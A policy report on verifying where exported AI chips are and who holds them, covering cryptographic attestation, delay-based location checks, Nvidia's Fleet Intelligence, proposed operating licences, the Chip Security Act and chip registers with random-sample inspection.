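The reports and customer files that BIS now requires are only as reliable as the people who write them, but the chip itself can provide some evidence. A secret key inside it can prove which chip it is, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Nvidia already sells chips with such keys and offers software that can estimate their location. A circuit that could stop a chip from running without a current licence is still a proposal.

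### A key instead of a sticker

A printed serial number costs almost nothing, and an inspector can read it when the chip is switched off. But anyone can copy it or move the label to another machine, as people allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Attestation, a cryptographic proof that a message comes from one particular chip, is much harder to fake. A simple version has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The private key should never leave the chip.
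2. Later, an inspector's server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The server uses the public key to check the signature.

Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature. The number is new each time, so a smuggler can't record an old reply and send it again. If he puts 1,000 genuine serial-number stickers on non-working copies, all 1,000 will fail the test.

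Nvidia's version also checks the chip's firmware, its built-in software. In a technical post about its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia explains that the chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and a program on the server collects them. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration.

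Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but it supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore cannot yet prove the identity of the H200s that BIS licensed for China. Hopper chips can produce signed evidence for some of Nvidia's other security products, so the limitation may be in this service rather than in the hardware.

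A valid signature does not show where the chip is. An operator in Malaysia could forward the challenge to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen and pass the genuine reply back to the inspector. The detour would add a delay that the inspector can measure.

### Distance from reply time

In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the challenge and times the signed reply:

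distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go to the chip and come back. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds:

200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres

The measured response time is consistent with the operator's claim that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from Singapore. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a round trip by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, which is longer than the measured time.

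The limit of 800 kilometres is much larger than the true distance because the formula counts all delay as travel time. A signal would take 3.1 milliseconds to travel to Kuala Lumpur and back through a straight fibre. The other 4.9 milliseconds might come from an indirect cable route, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which removes delay from temporary congestion but not from an indirect route. It can also subtract the usual signing time, but then a cheat who has found a way to sign faster can make the chip seem closer than it is.

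A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server that contacted it. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. A slow reply could mean that the chip was smuggled or that the data centre has a poor connection.

A smuggler who delays a reply can only make the chip look farther away, because the signal cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. But a smuggler who extracts the private key can put it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which will answer promptly while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A cautious inspector should also calculate the distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because some radio links are faster than fibre. At that speed, an 8-millisecond reply gives a limit of 1,200 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.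 A 20-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen at fibre speed but not at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Using several landmarks helps, since the chip has to be within the distance limit for each one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that early prototypes can still only locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. An error of 300 miles corresponds to about 5 milliseconds of unexplained delay. This is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not for Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. Officials there would have to accept either false alarms about lawful chips or missed smuggled ones. The estimate comes from a discussion among specialists, and the memo gives no error rates and no results against someone trying to cheat.

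Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers delay-based checks feasible within about a year and relatively cheap, because they use the attestation that chips already have. But they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. For example, the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong could not have responded to a check while boxed. Avellar suggests using delay as a first check and, if a result looks wrong, sending an inspector or asking for a live video tour.

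### Operating licences bound to one chip

An operating licence would be a digital message that works on only one chip, whereas an export licence can be made to cover any chips of the right model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this idea offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Engineers would design the chip to perform operations only if it has a licence.

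In one possible design, the chip produces a random number and its owner sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing the number, the chip's identity and a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, then deducts each operation from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets another licence.

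A second chip would reject the message because the identity and the random number would not match, and the first chip would accept it only once. A trader therefore could not sell copies of the message, whereas timber buyers in Laos used the same auction papers several times. But he could still sell the chip with its remaining allowance, and a smuggled chip would keep working until the allowance ran out. The authority would then need a reason to refuse the next licence, such as a failed location check.

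Putting a time limit on a licence is harder than it sounds, because the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot stop or turn back. Counting operations avoids this. An H200 running at full speed for 90 days performs about 1.54 × 10²² operations:

1,979 trillion × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.54 × 10²²

An owner who used the chip half the time could make this allowance last 180 days, so the time limit would only be approximate.

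Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways of building the meter:

- Small security blocks spread across the chip could each check licences and keep count. One proposal uses 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, at most 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A cheat would have many blocks to defeat, but each is physically exposed.
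- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could supervise everything that enters or leaves the chip. This is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- Engineers could adapt the counters that H100s already have for operations and data traffic. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and firmware can reach them.

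Ansari classifies on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that chips with metering would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

| Technique | Status in December 2026 | Works when the chip is off? | How to defeat it |
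|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | In use | Yes | Copy or move the label |
| Attestation | In shipped chips | No | Extract the private key |
| Location by delay | Prototypes and software that use shipped chips | No | Extract the private key, or keep the chip offline |
| Operating licence | Proposed | No | Tamper with the meter, or steal the authority's signing key |

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

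Nvidia first described the software behind Fleet Intelligence in late 2025, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for running data centres more efficiently. It has been generally available since May 2026 and is free. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records how busy the chips are, their temperature and power use, faults in their memory and connections, and their firmware and settings. It sends these data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change anything on the server, and its code is public.

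The service also shows where the servers are, but the strength of this evidence depends on how the location is determined. Operators can group servers by site, and if an operator merely enrols a server under the name "Johor", the location is only the operator's declaration. A signed and timed reply would be much better evidence. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia's software could estimate a chip's country from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. However, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location in government audits.

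Nvidia made the service compulsory in stages. By early November 2026, cloud companies in South-east Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which gave companies a real incentive to enrol. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees in private.

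The company says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is far fewer than the 879,868 BIS had approved for China alone by May. The company's total includes chips worldwide, so it doesn't show how many belong to the neoclouds that now have to enrol.

Companies that buy chips for their own use may also escape the requirement, since they are not cloud companies. The South-east Asian buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly presented itself as buying for its own use. Nvidia is also asking cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use the chips remotely, according to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC (World Journal, *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*).

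### Who sees the data, and what happens when they stop

The operator sees its own chips on a dashboard and can download reports to show BIS in an audit. Accounts conflict on what Nvidia can see. TechSpot reported that Nvidia could see if its chips were in places where they weren't allowed. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and World Journal likewise says that the software doesn't automatically send Nvidia data for catching smugglers. Since the data go to a service that Nvidia runs, the limit on what it sees probably comes from the service's terms and settings, which Nvidia could change.

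None of these accounts describes a live feed to BIS. If BIS audits an operator once a year, chips could leave the day after an audit and BIS might not find out for twelve months, unless Nvidia or the operator told it.

A chip that stops reporting keeps working, because the software cannot switch it off. The operator can receive an alert, which helps if someone has stolen chips from the data centre but not if the operator is smuggling them. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties or procedures for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

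Silence alone is hard to interpret, because a chip may be broken, in storage or disconnected, or someone may have removed the agent. Suppose 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are silent for such reasons on an ordinary day, and the operator sells another 50 to a smuggler. An inspector that day sees 150 silent chips and cannot tell which are gone. A month later, most of the 100 are reporting again and the 50 are still missing. Requiring operators to explain any silence longer than 30 days would therefore leave far fewer chips to account for. Tang and Tran similarly recommend using location data to decide which chips to investigate first, not as proof of smuggling.

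### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its requirement at any time, and other chipmakers need not have one. The Chip Security Act would create a legal requirement, though Congress has made the bill more flexible since 2025. The version published that year gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee would also allow a "chip security mechanism" to be a regular on-site inventory or an American company's certification that it still controls all its chips.

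The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's briefing *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) lists the possible mechanisms as audits, periodic statements by licence holders and location checks by "ping" (a short message with a timed reply). Chipmakers would have to report credible information that their products had been diverted. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

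The sponsors' best chance of passing the Chip Security Act is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final text.

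On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the joint version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was then likely to become law, but it would have no legal force until both chambers passed the package and the president signed it.

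According to Eastland, the Act will direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the department accepts inventory monitoring alone, an exporter might comply with a periodic count and never send a chip a challenge. The count would then need an independent inspector.

### Backdoors, privacy and older chips

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, warning that if governments could use them to control chips after sale, hackers could use them too. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company said (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This risk is a serious argument against operating licences. A thief with the authority's signing key could issue unlimited allowances, and an attack that shut down the authority would eventually stop legitimate data centres.

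The argument is weaker against location checks, because they don't give anyone the power to switch the chip off. The chip only has to sign a number and return it. The mechanism doesn't have to be secret either, as Nvidia showed by publishing the agent's code. The agent does add another program to the server, and a flaw in it could help an intruder, but data centres already run a lot of monitoring software.

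Some smugglers will have help from governments with good laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues want designs that resist physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. Ansari considers an unbreakable chip unrealistic and proposes one that shows evidence of tampering, an approach used in international nuclear inspections. This seems the more sensible goal for chips in Malaysia, where inspectors might be able to visit. Tang and Tran note that American leverage is limited in China, and evidence of tampering is useless there if inspectors can't see it.

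Foreign customers may object even to a secure system if the US government can ask for the results. Tang and Tran warn that extra conditions can heighten other countries' fears of espionage and encourage them to build their own computing industries. O'Gara and colleagues argue that trustworthy location reports could spare buyers from restrictions on their whole country, which the US government may impose if it fears that chips are reaching China through there. Honest owners could use the reports to show that they still have their chips. Buyers will find this argument more convincing if BIS gives them faster or larger licences in return for the reports.

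A location check by itself reveals little about a business beyond which chips it has, roughly where they are and whether they are switched on. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each chip is, which a competitor would like to know. The agent could leave this out of its reports to BIS.

Monitoring what the chips are used for would be far more intrusive. Ansari cites tests in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in these tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Even a reliable version would only distinguish training from other computing, so it could not show whether a tenant was prohibited from using the chips.

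Eastland reports that Nvidia and others in an industry group had also called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, but it is still fair to call it untested against determined smugglers. Avellar argues that a check can be worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, even when some smugglers get past it.

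Investigating alarms is expensive, even though the software is cheap. If a system covered a million chips and raised a false alarm about 1% of them each month, officials would have 10,000 false alarms a month to investigate. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar doubts this would make up for the agency's lack of resources. Private auditors could do some of the work, though BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

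Chips already sold are a harder problem because no new law can add a licence circuit to them. Without attestation, Fleet Intelligence must rely on unsigned reports from an H100 or H200, and a dishonest operator could invent those reports. Many H200s will still be useful for years, and smugglers will have a reason to prefer them if only newer chips' locations can be verified. Supporters of hardware checks can argue that old chips matter less each year, since one B300 has the computing power of about 3.4 H200s.

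## A register that ties each licence to particular chips

An inspector who visits a data centre in Malaysia needs to know which chips should be there, and BIS's records do not show this. Avellar notes that licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over time, not what a site holds today, and that BIS's general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS approved in advance had to keep such logs and report twice a year. A chip register is a database that records each controlled chip's unique identity, holder, place and status. It would extend a similar duty to everyone who holds the chips.

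### How the proposals developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal for helping governments check whether companies and other governments were obeying rules on training large AI models, a purpose that had little to do with smuggling. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips, so they would need a complete list to draw from. Tracking would start at the factory, with a count of the silicon wafers to be cut into chips. Each company that cut, packaged or shipped them would answer for any that disappeared in its hands. When a chip reached its final owner, its number would go into a directory under that owner's name.

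*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Washington think tank CNAS, applied the idea to export controls. It proposed that BIS run the register and collect the data through licences with a presumption of approval. The United States could set this up without waiting for a treaty.

Sastry and colleagues later described an international register where producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, but left open how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued for following chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because all advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, while a hidden data centre may be hard to find and several can work as one. In their simplest version, which needs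 no new technology, inspectors count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that none leave.

CNAS (2025) suggested the more modest step of having companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. CNAS thought BIS could require this under its existing powers. That may be optimistic. A federal court struck down EPA's tracking codes for refrigerant because Congress had not clearly authorised them.

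Other proposals from 2025 are much more ambitious. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies begin with unique numbers and a register, then add a formal chain of custody and required security hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a register as part of a system for halting the training of dangerous models. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid its members to sell or transfer any AI chip unless a treaty body had authorised the transfer and was tracking it.

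| Proposal | Who would run it | Chips covered | What it would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips, perhaps not those of individuals | Owner, resale, damage |
| CNAS | BIS | Exported controlled chips, perhaps not purchases of eight or fewer | Owner, resale, loss, destruction |
| Sastry and colleagues | An international effort | New, cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Transfers |
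| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The United States and its allies | State-of-the-art chips | Owner and transfers, from factory to destruction |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international body | Chips above a performance threshold | Owner, transfers, location, declared purpose |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A treaty body | All AI chips of member states | Each authorised sale or transfer |
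| Avellar | BIS | American exports and, if possible, later re-exports | Serial number, owner |

To enforce an export licence, BIS needs to know which chips left under it and who has them now. It does not need a description of every AI model the chips have trained, though a government enforcing limits on training might want one. A register without those descriptions is easier to keep accurate, and companies have less reason to resist it.

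Ansari rates chip registers as feasible in the near term, meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. It is harder to write rules that dishonest holders cannot get around.

### The minimum design

The failures in the timber, ivory and refrigerant trades suggest five requirements:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and enters it in the register before the chip leaves the factory.
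2. The entry shows the number of the licence under which the chip was exported, or the exception that applied.
3. A holder gets approval before handing the chip to anyone else.
4. BIS deducts each shipment from the licence at once and cancels whatever remains when the licence expires.
5. The entry stays open until an inspector or the manufacturer confirms that somebody has destroyed the chip.

Registration has to begin at manufacture, because a register that covered only declared exports would have missed the chips that the Gatekeeper network allegedly bought inside the United States. If the register had covered every chip from the factory onwards, the American buyer would have had to explain where its chips were.

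Most of the proposals would have owners report a transfer, possibly after it has happened. This works about as well as prior approval when the seller is honest, but if a dishonest seller does not report, BIS learns of the transfer only after the chip has gone, if at all. If sales needed prior approval, a buyer who found no approval in the register would know that the sale was unlawful and could not later claim to have bought the chip in good faith. BIS could automatically approve sales to buyers it has already checked, so routine sales would take minutes. Sales to unknown buyers would take longer, which is reasonable.

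### Two balances

Two sums show whether the records agree. One is for the licence:

authorised = shipped + unused + cancelled

The other is for each holder over a period, such as a quarter:

opening stock + receipts − transfers − losses − seizures − retirements = closing stock

Reconciliation means comparing the two sides of each sum. If an exporter ships 1,100 chips under a licence for 1,000, the licence sum fails. If an operator should have 600 chips and an inspector counts 550, the holder's sum fails, and the operator has to explain the difference.

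A swapped chip doesn't change the totals, so the inspector also needs to compare the chip numbers in the register with those on the chips in the racks. The totals help the inspector decide where to look first.

When an operator reports a chip as lost, the register should keep the entry open and mark it as missing, in case the operator has sold the chip. The chip's number will then trigger an alert if it later turns up in another country.

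### One shipment from sale to scrap

In the hypothetical shipment of 700 H200s to a Malaysian operator, most questions went unanswered because everyone reported only totals. Suppose instead that the register lists the chips individually, numbered 1 to 700. Suppose also that the operator has borrowed against some of them and that a few eventually break.

| Event | Operator | Buyer | Lender | Customs | Destroyed |
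|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exporter ships 1–700 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The operator resells 601–700 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lender repossesses 401–600 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Customs seizes 651–700 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| The operator retires 1–30 | 370 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 700. The licence was for 1,000, so 300 chips are unused after the shipment. When the licence expires, BIS moves those 300 from "unused" to "cancelled", and nobody can ship them later. The operator's own balance is:

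0 + 700 − 300 − 0 − 0 − 30 = 370

The 300 transfers are the 100 chips it resold and the 200 it lost to the lender.

For the resale, BIS checks the buyer and issues a new authorisation for chips 601 to 700. The operator's authority over them ends at the same moment. When customs officers later find 50 H200s at the port, they can see from the numbers that the chips came from the buyer. Under the old totals, the operator would have been equally suspect.

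The lender's contract lets it take the chips if the operator stops paying. That settles who owns them, but BIS has never checked whether the lender should have 200 H200s. Under the register's rules, the lender could be allowed to store the chips at a declared address but need approval before it runs, sells or moves them. Without that requirement, a smuggler could set up a shell company as his lender, stop paying it and let it collect the chips.

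An honest lender would benefit if the register also showed its claim. The operator then couldn't sell chips 401 to 600 without the lender's knowledge, because BIS would refuse the transfer until the lender agreed. Lenders might accept the paperwork for this reason alone.

When the operator reports 30 broken chips, an inspector has a reason to look at them before closing the entries. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% of them were replaced each year. At that rate, about two of 400 chips would fail each year. Thirty failures in one year could result from a cooling fault, or the operator might have sold 28 of the chips and reported them as broken.

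### What a seizure should change

The 50 seized chips keep their numbers and their history, but the authorisation that covered them should end. BIS approved a particular buyer and use, and the chips were at a port when they should have been in that buyer's racks. If customs sells them, the new owner needs an authorisation in its own name that lists all 50 numbers and states that the government seized them. Even if a court returns the chips to the buyer, BIS should check the buyer again before restoring the authorisation, and it should do so quickly if the seizure was a mistake.

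The seizure also should not give the buyer room to import 50 more. Suppose a company may hold 100 chips and tries to smuggle all of them, and customs catches half of each shipment. If seized chips still count against its limit, it buys 100 and gets 50 through. If a seizure frees its quota, it can replace the 50 that customs took, then 25, and so on:

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 chips bought, of which 100 get through

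Chips seized from a smuggler should continue to count against his limit, because otherwise being caught would let him double his output. The chips he gets through should also continue to count, whether he reports them lost or says nothing. A company whose chips were really stolen could ask BIS for permission to replace them, and BIS could decide after an investigation.

The chips in the customs warehouse are also still in Malaysia. If the country has an allocation, they should count toward its total until someone exports or destroys them. The 1961 drug convention has a similar rule, which deducts from a country's new supply any seized drugs that its government releases.

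### Whether companies should trade compute allowances

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas for chip production, which they compare with US quotas for controlled drugs, and limits on how many chips each buyer may purchase. A government that sets such limits has to decide whether a company may sell any allowance it does not need.

Suppose two approved operators in Malaysia are each allowed to hold 1,000 H200s, but one wants 600 and the other wants 1,400. If the first can transfer 400 of its allowance to the second, both get what they want and the country's total stays at 2,000. Economists make the same argument for trading pollution permits.

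Chip allowances need stricter rules than sulphur dioxide permits for two reasons. First, a ton of sulphur dioxide does broadly similar harm whoever emits it, but BIS cares a great deal about who has the chips, so a buyer of allowances has to pass the same checks as a new applicant. Second, a large company could buy the allowances of 20 small ones and build the kind of cluster that the limits were meant to prevent. A cap on each corporate group's allowances would stop this, provided BIS knew who owned the companies.

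The other difference is that a chip keeps working for years. If both operators already have 1,000 chips and the first sells its allowance for 400 of them, the second can import 400 more while the first keeps all of its own. The country then has 2,400 chips under a limit of 2,000. The register should let a company sell only allowance that isn't already covering a chip. It should also measure transfers in aggregate TPP, since an allowance for 400 H200s (6,332,800 TPP) would cover only 117 B300s.

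With these limits, trading between approved companies seems worth allowing. An open exchange would be much riskier. An export licence should not be for sale at all, because it is a decision about named parties.

### Checking a random sample

Even a perfect database is unverified until someone inspects the chips. Inspectors cannot check every chip, but they can detect large losses by checking a surprisingly small random sample.

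Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a data centre and 100 of them, or 1%, are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 99%. The chance that 300 chosen chips are all present is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because she does not check the same chip twice.) To choose the sample size for any probability of detection *p* and missing share *m*:

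number to check = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.01 the answer is 298.1, so she checks 299. The result depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. A sample of 300 works almost equally well for 10,000 chips and for a million, as long as 1% are gone. It works badly for small thefts:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds at least one |
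|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

To have a 95% chance of catching the theft of ten chips, an inspector would have to check about 2,600.

CNAS used the same formula for the whole world. With a million exported chips, BIS would need to check about 229 every six months to have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 had disappeared. If the stock grew to ten million, the same 10,000 would be 0.1% of it, and BIS would need about ten times as many checks, or roughly one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS chose 10,000 because a leading AI developer needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so BIS can tolerate missing a few.

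These probabilities rest on several assumptions:

- The register lists every chip. An inspector cannot draw the number of a chip that never entered it.
- The choice is random, and the holder does not learn it in time to fetch the missing chips.
- The holder cannot show the same chip at two sites.
- An absent chip counts as missing unless the holder can prove where it is.
- Nobody can copy a chip's identity.

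The last assumption is the weakest in practice, as the Super Micro case suggests. If smugglers leave convincing copies in place of 50 of the 100 missing chips, only the other 50 are detectable, and the inspector's chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. If they copy all 100, it falls to zero, however many she checks. Avellar recommends reading serial numbers first, then confirming them through attestation on a running chip. Ansari mentions that tiny random differences between chips could also serve as fingerprints, though researchers still have to establish how secure this is.

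Inspectors would not need to travel to every site. CNAS and Avellar both suggest that BIS give owners the numbers of a few chips and require them to mail those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Avellar suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. This would add little work for data centres. At the replacement rate in the study Avellar cites, they already swap out about nine of every 2,000 chips each year, and the inspections would add one more.

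Meeting the deadline does not prove that the chip was in the country. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a chip back in time. CNAS assumes that shipments out of China would be easy to detect or too difficult to arrange, and Avellar would require a well-known courier whose records show where the parcel came from. A smuggler could get around both obstacles by carrying the chip across the border and posting it locally. Still, he would have to do this every time BIS drew one of his numbers, and it is inconvenient to send back a chip that is in use in a Shenzhen cluster.

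### Lessons from nuclear accounting

Several of the proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA tracks the nuclear material that countries declare, inspects their facilities and uses cameras to watch material between visits. Ansari compares the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material with a register that follows chips from factory to destruction.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium. Uranium is often a powder or a gas, which inspectors have to weigh or measure with some error each time. Each chip is a separate object with its own number, so the register should match the chips in the racks exactly. But chips are small, widely traded and useful to ordinary businesses, and they leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to find.

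Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect forbidden training runs, a much more demanding task than finding missing chips. To have a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 of ten million chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The sample is nearly 50 times the size of CNAS's for the same stock because about a hundred of the fast chips Shavit assumed could complete such a run in a year. A body that only had to detect the disappearance of 10,000 chips could be much smaller.

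The IAEA once concentrated on inspecting facilities that countries had declared, which helped Iraq to hide a nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Avellar, the agency then began to consider all the information it had about a country. Random checks of registered chips would similarly miss unregistered ones, so governments would also need to compare the register with factory output and customs records, and to investigate data centres that use far more electricity than their registered chips could.

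### Secrecy, cost and corruption

Companies can reasonably object that a register would show competitors how much computing power they have and when they are buying more. A leak would also show thieves and foreign armies where the world's AI data centres are. Sastry and colleagues reply that governments already track many economic transactions, and suggest limiting registration to chips or quantities where individuals' privacy matters least. Access could also be limited, since a buyer needs to know only whether one chip is lawful to buy, and an inspector needs only the list for one building. BIS would still see everything, which foreign customers may dislike more than competitors seeing their data. They might accept an international body more easily, but it would take years to create.

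The direct cost looks modest. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000, with most of the money paying for 33 staff. The lower figure is about 2.4% of BIS's requested budget for 2027. However, the estimate dates from 2023 and covers inspections, not the approval of every resale or the investigation of chips that do not arrive. Companies would also have costs. Exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as CNAS suggests, would spare small laboratories, but a smuggler could then place many small orders under different names. Registering those chips too, but inspecting them less often, would be safer.

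A corrupt official could approve a sale to a front company, or certify that he saw chips destroyed when they are actually on their way to China. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a tamper-proof database, possibly a blockchain (a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change). That would stop an official from altering the record later, but not from making a false entry, like those for nonexistent trees in Brazil.

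Dividing the work helps more. One office can approve transfers, another can choose the sample, and somebody from outside both can witness the destruction. Anyone trying to corrupt the process then has to bribe several people who may not know each other. Rewards for informers make bribery riskier still. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip export violations to BIS. The Senate had already passed the bill when the paper appeared. Even these measures might have failed in Cambodia, where officials could not say how much seized timber the state had sold.

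### Chips outside the register

Millions of chips are already in use, and some have disappeared. By Epoch AI's count, chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s had allegedly been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this total as neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and much smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

A government could give owners a deadline to register the chips they already have, but this could legalise smuggled chips, as the 1986 registrations did with illegal ivory. The risk is easier to limit with chips, because manufacturers probably have the serial numbers of those they sold. BIS could accept an old chip only if its owner can show how it passed to them from the first buyer. It could mark the rest as unverified, without giving permission to resell them. Many honest owners will have lost some of the papers,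 so they would need time and a way to appeal.

BIS has no power to register chips that China designs and makes itself. Under the draft treaty, a treaty body would monitor chip factories in all member states, and members would by default refuse sales to outsiders. This helps only if the countries that make the chips join. Sastry and colleagues argue that it would be hard to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the most advanced level. They are probably right, but a country outside the treaty does not need to keep its factory secret. An American register can still show whether chips under American rules are at the locations given in their licences, which is a narrower aim than controlling the world's computing power.

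A developer might also divide a large training run between many small sites, each below the size at which a government requires registration, and Rahman finds that this is becoming technically feasible. This is a serious problem for rules that register buildings or clusters. It is less serious for a register of individual chips, which lists each chip whether it is one of ten in an office or one of 10,000 in a data centre. Spreading the work also wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips and must hide more purchases. Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states.

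Old, unregistered chips weaken this answer because a developer can mix them with new ones in the same training run, and any exemption for small purchases weakens it too. Rahman also recommends that governments consider memory as well as speed when they decide which groups of chips to register, since some older chips are slow but can hold large models. TPP doesn't measure memory, so a register based on TPP alone would leave out some useful chips.
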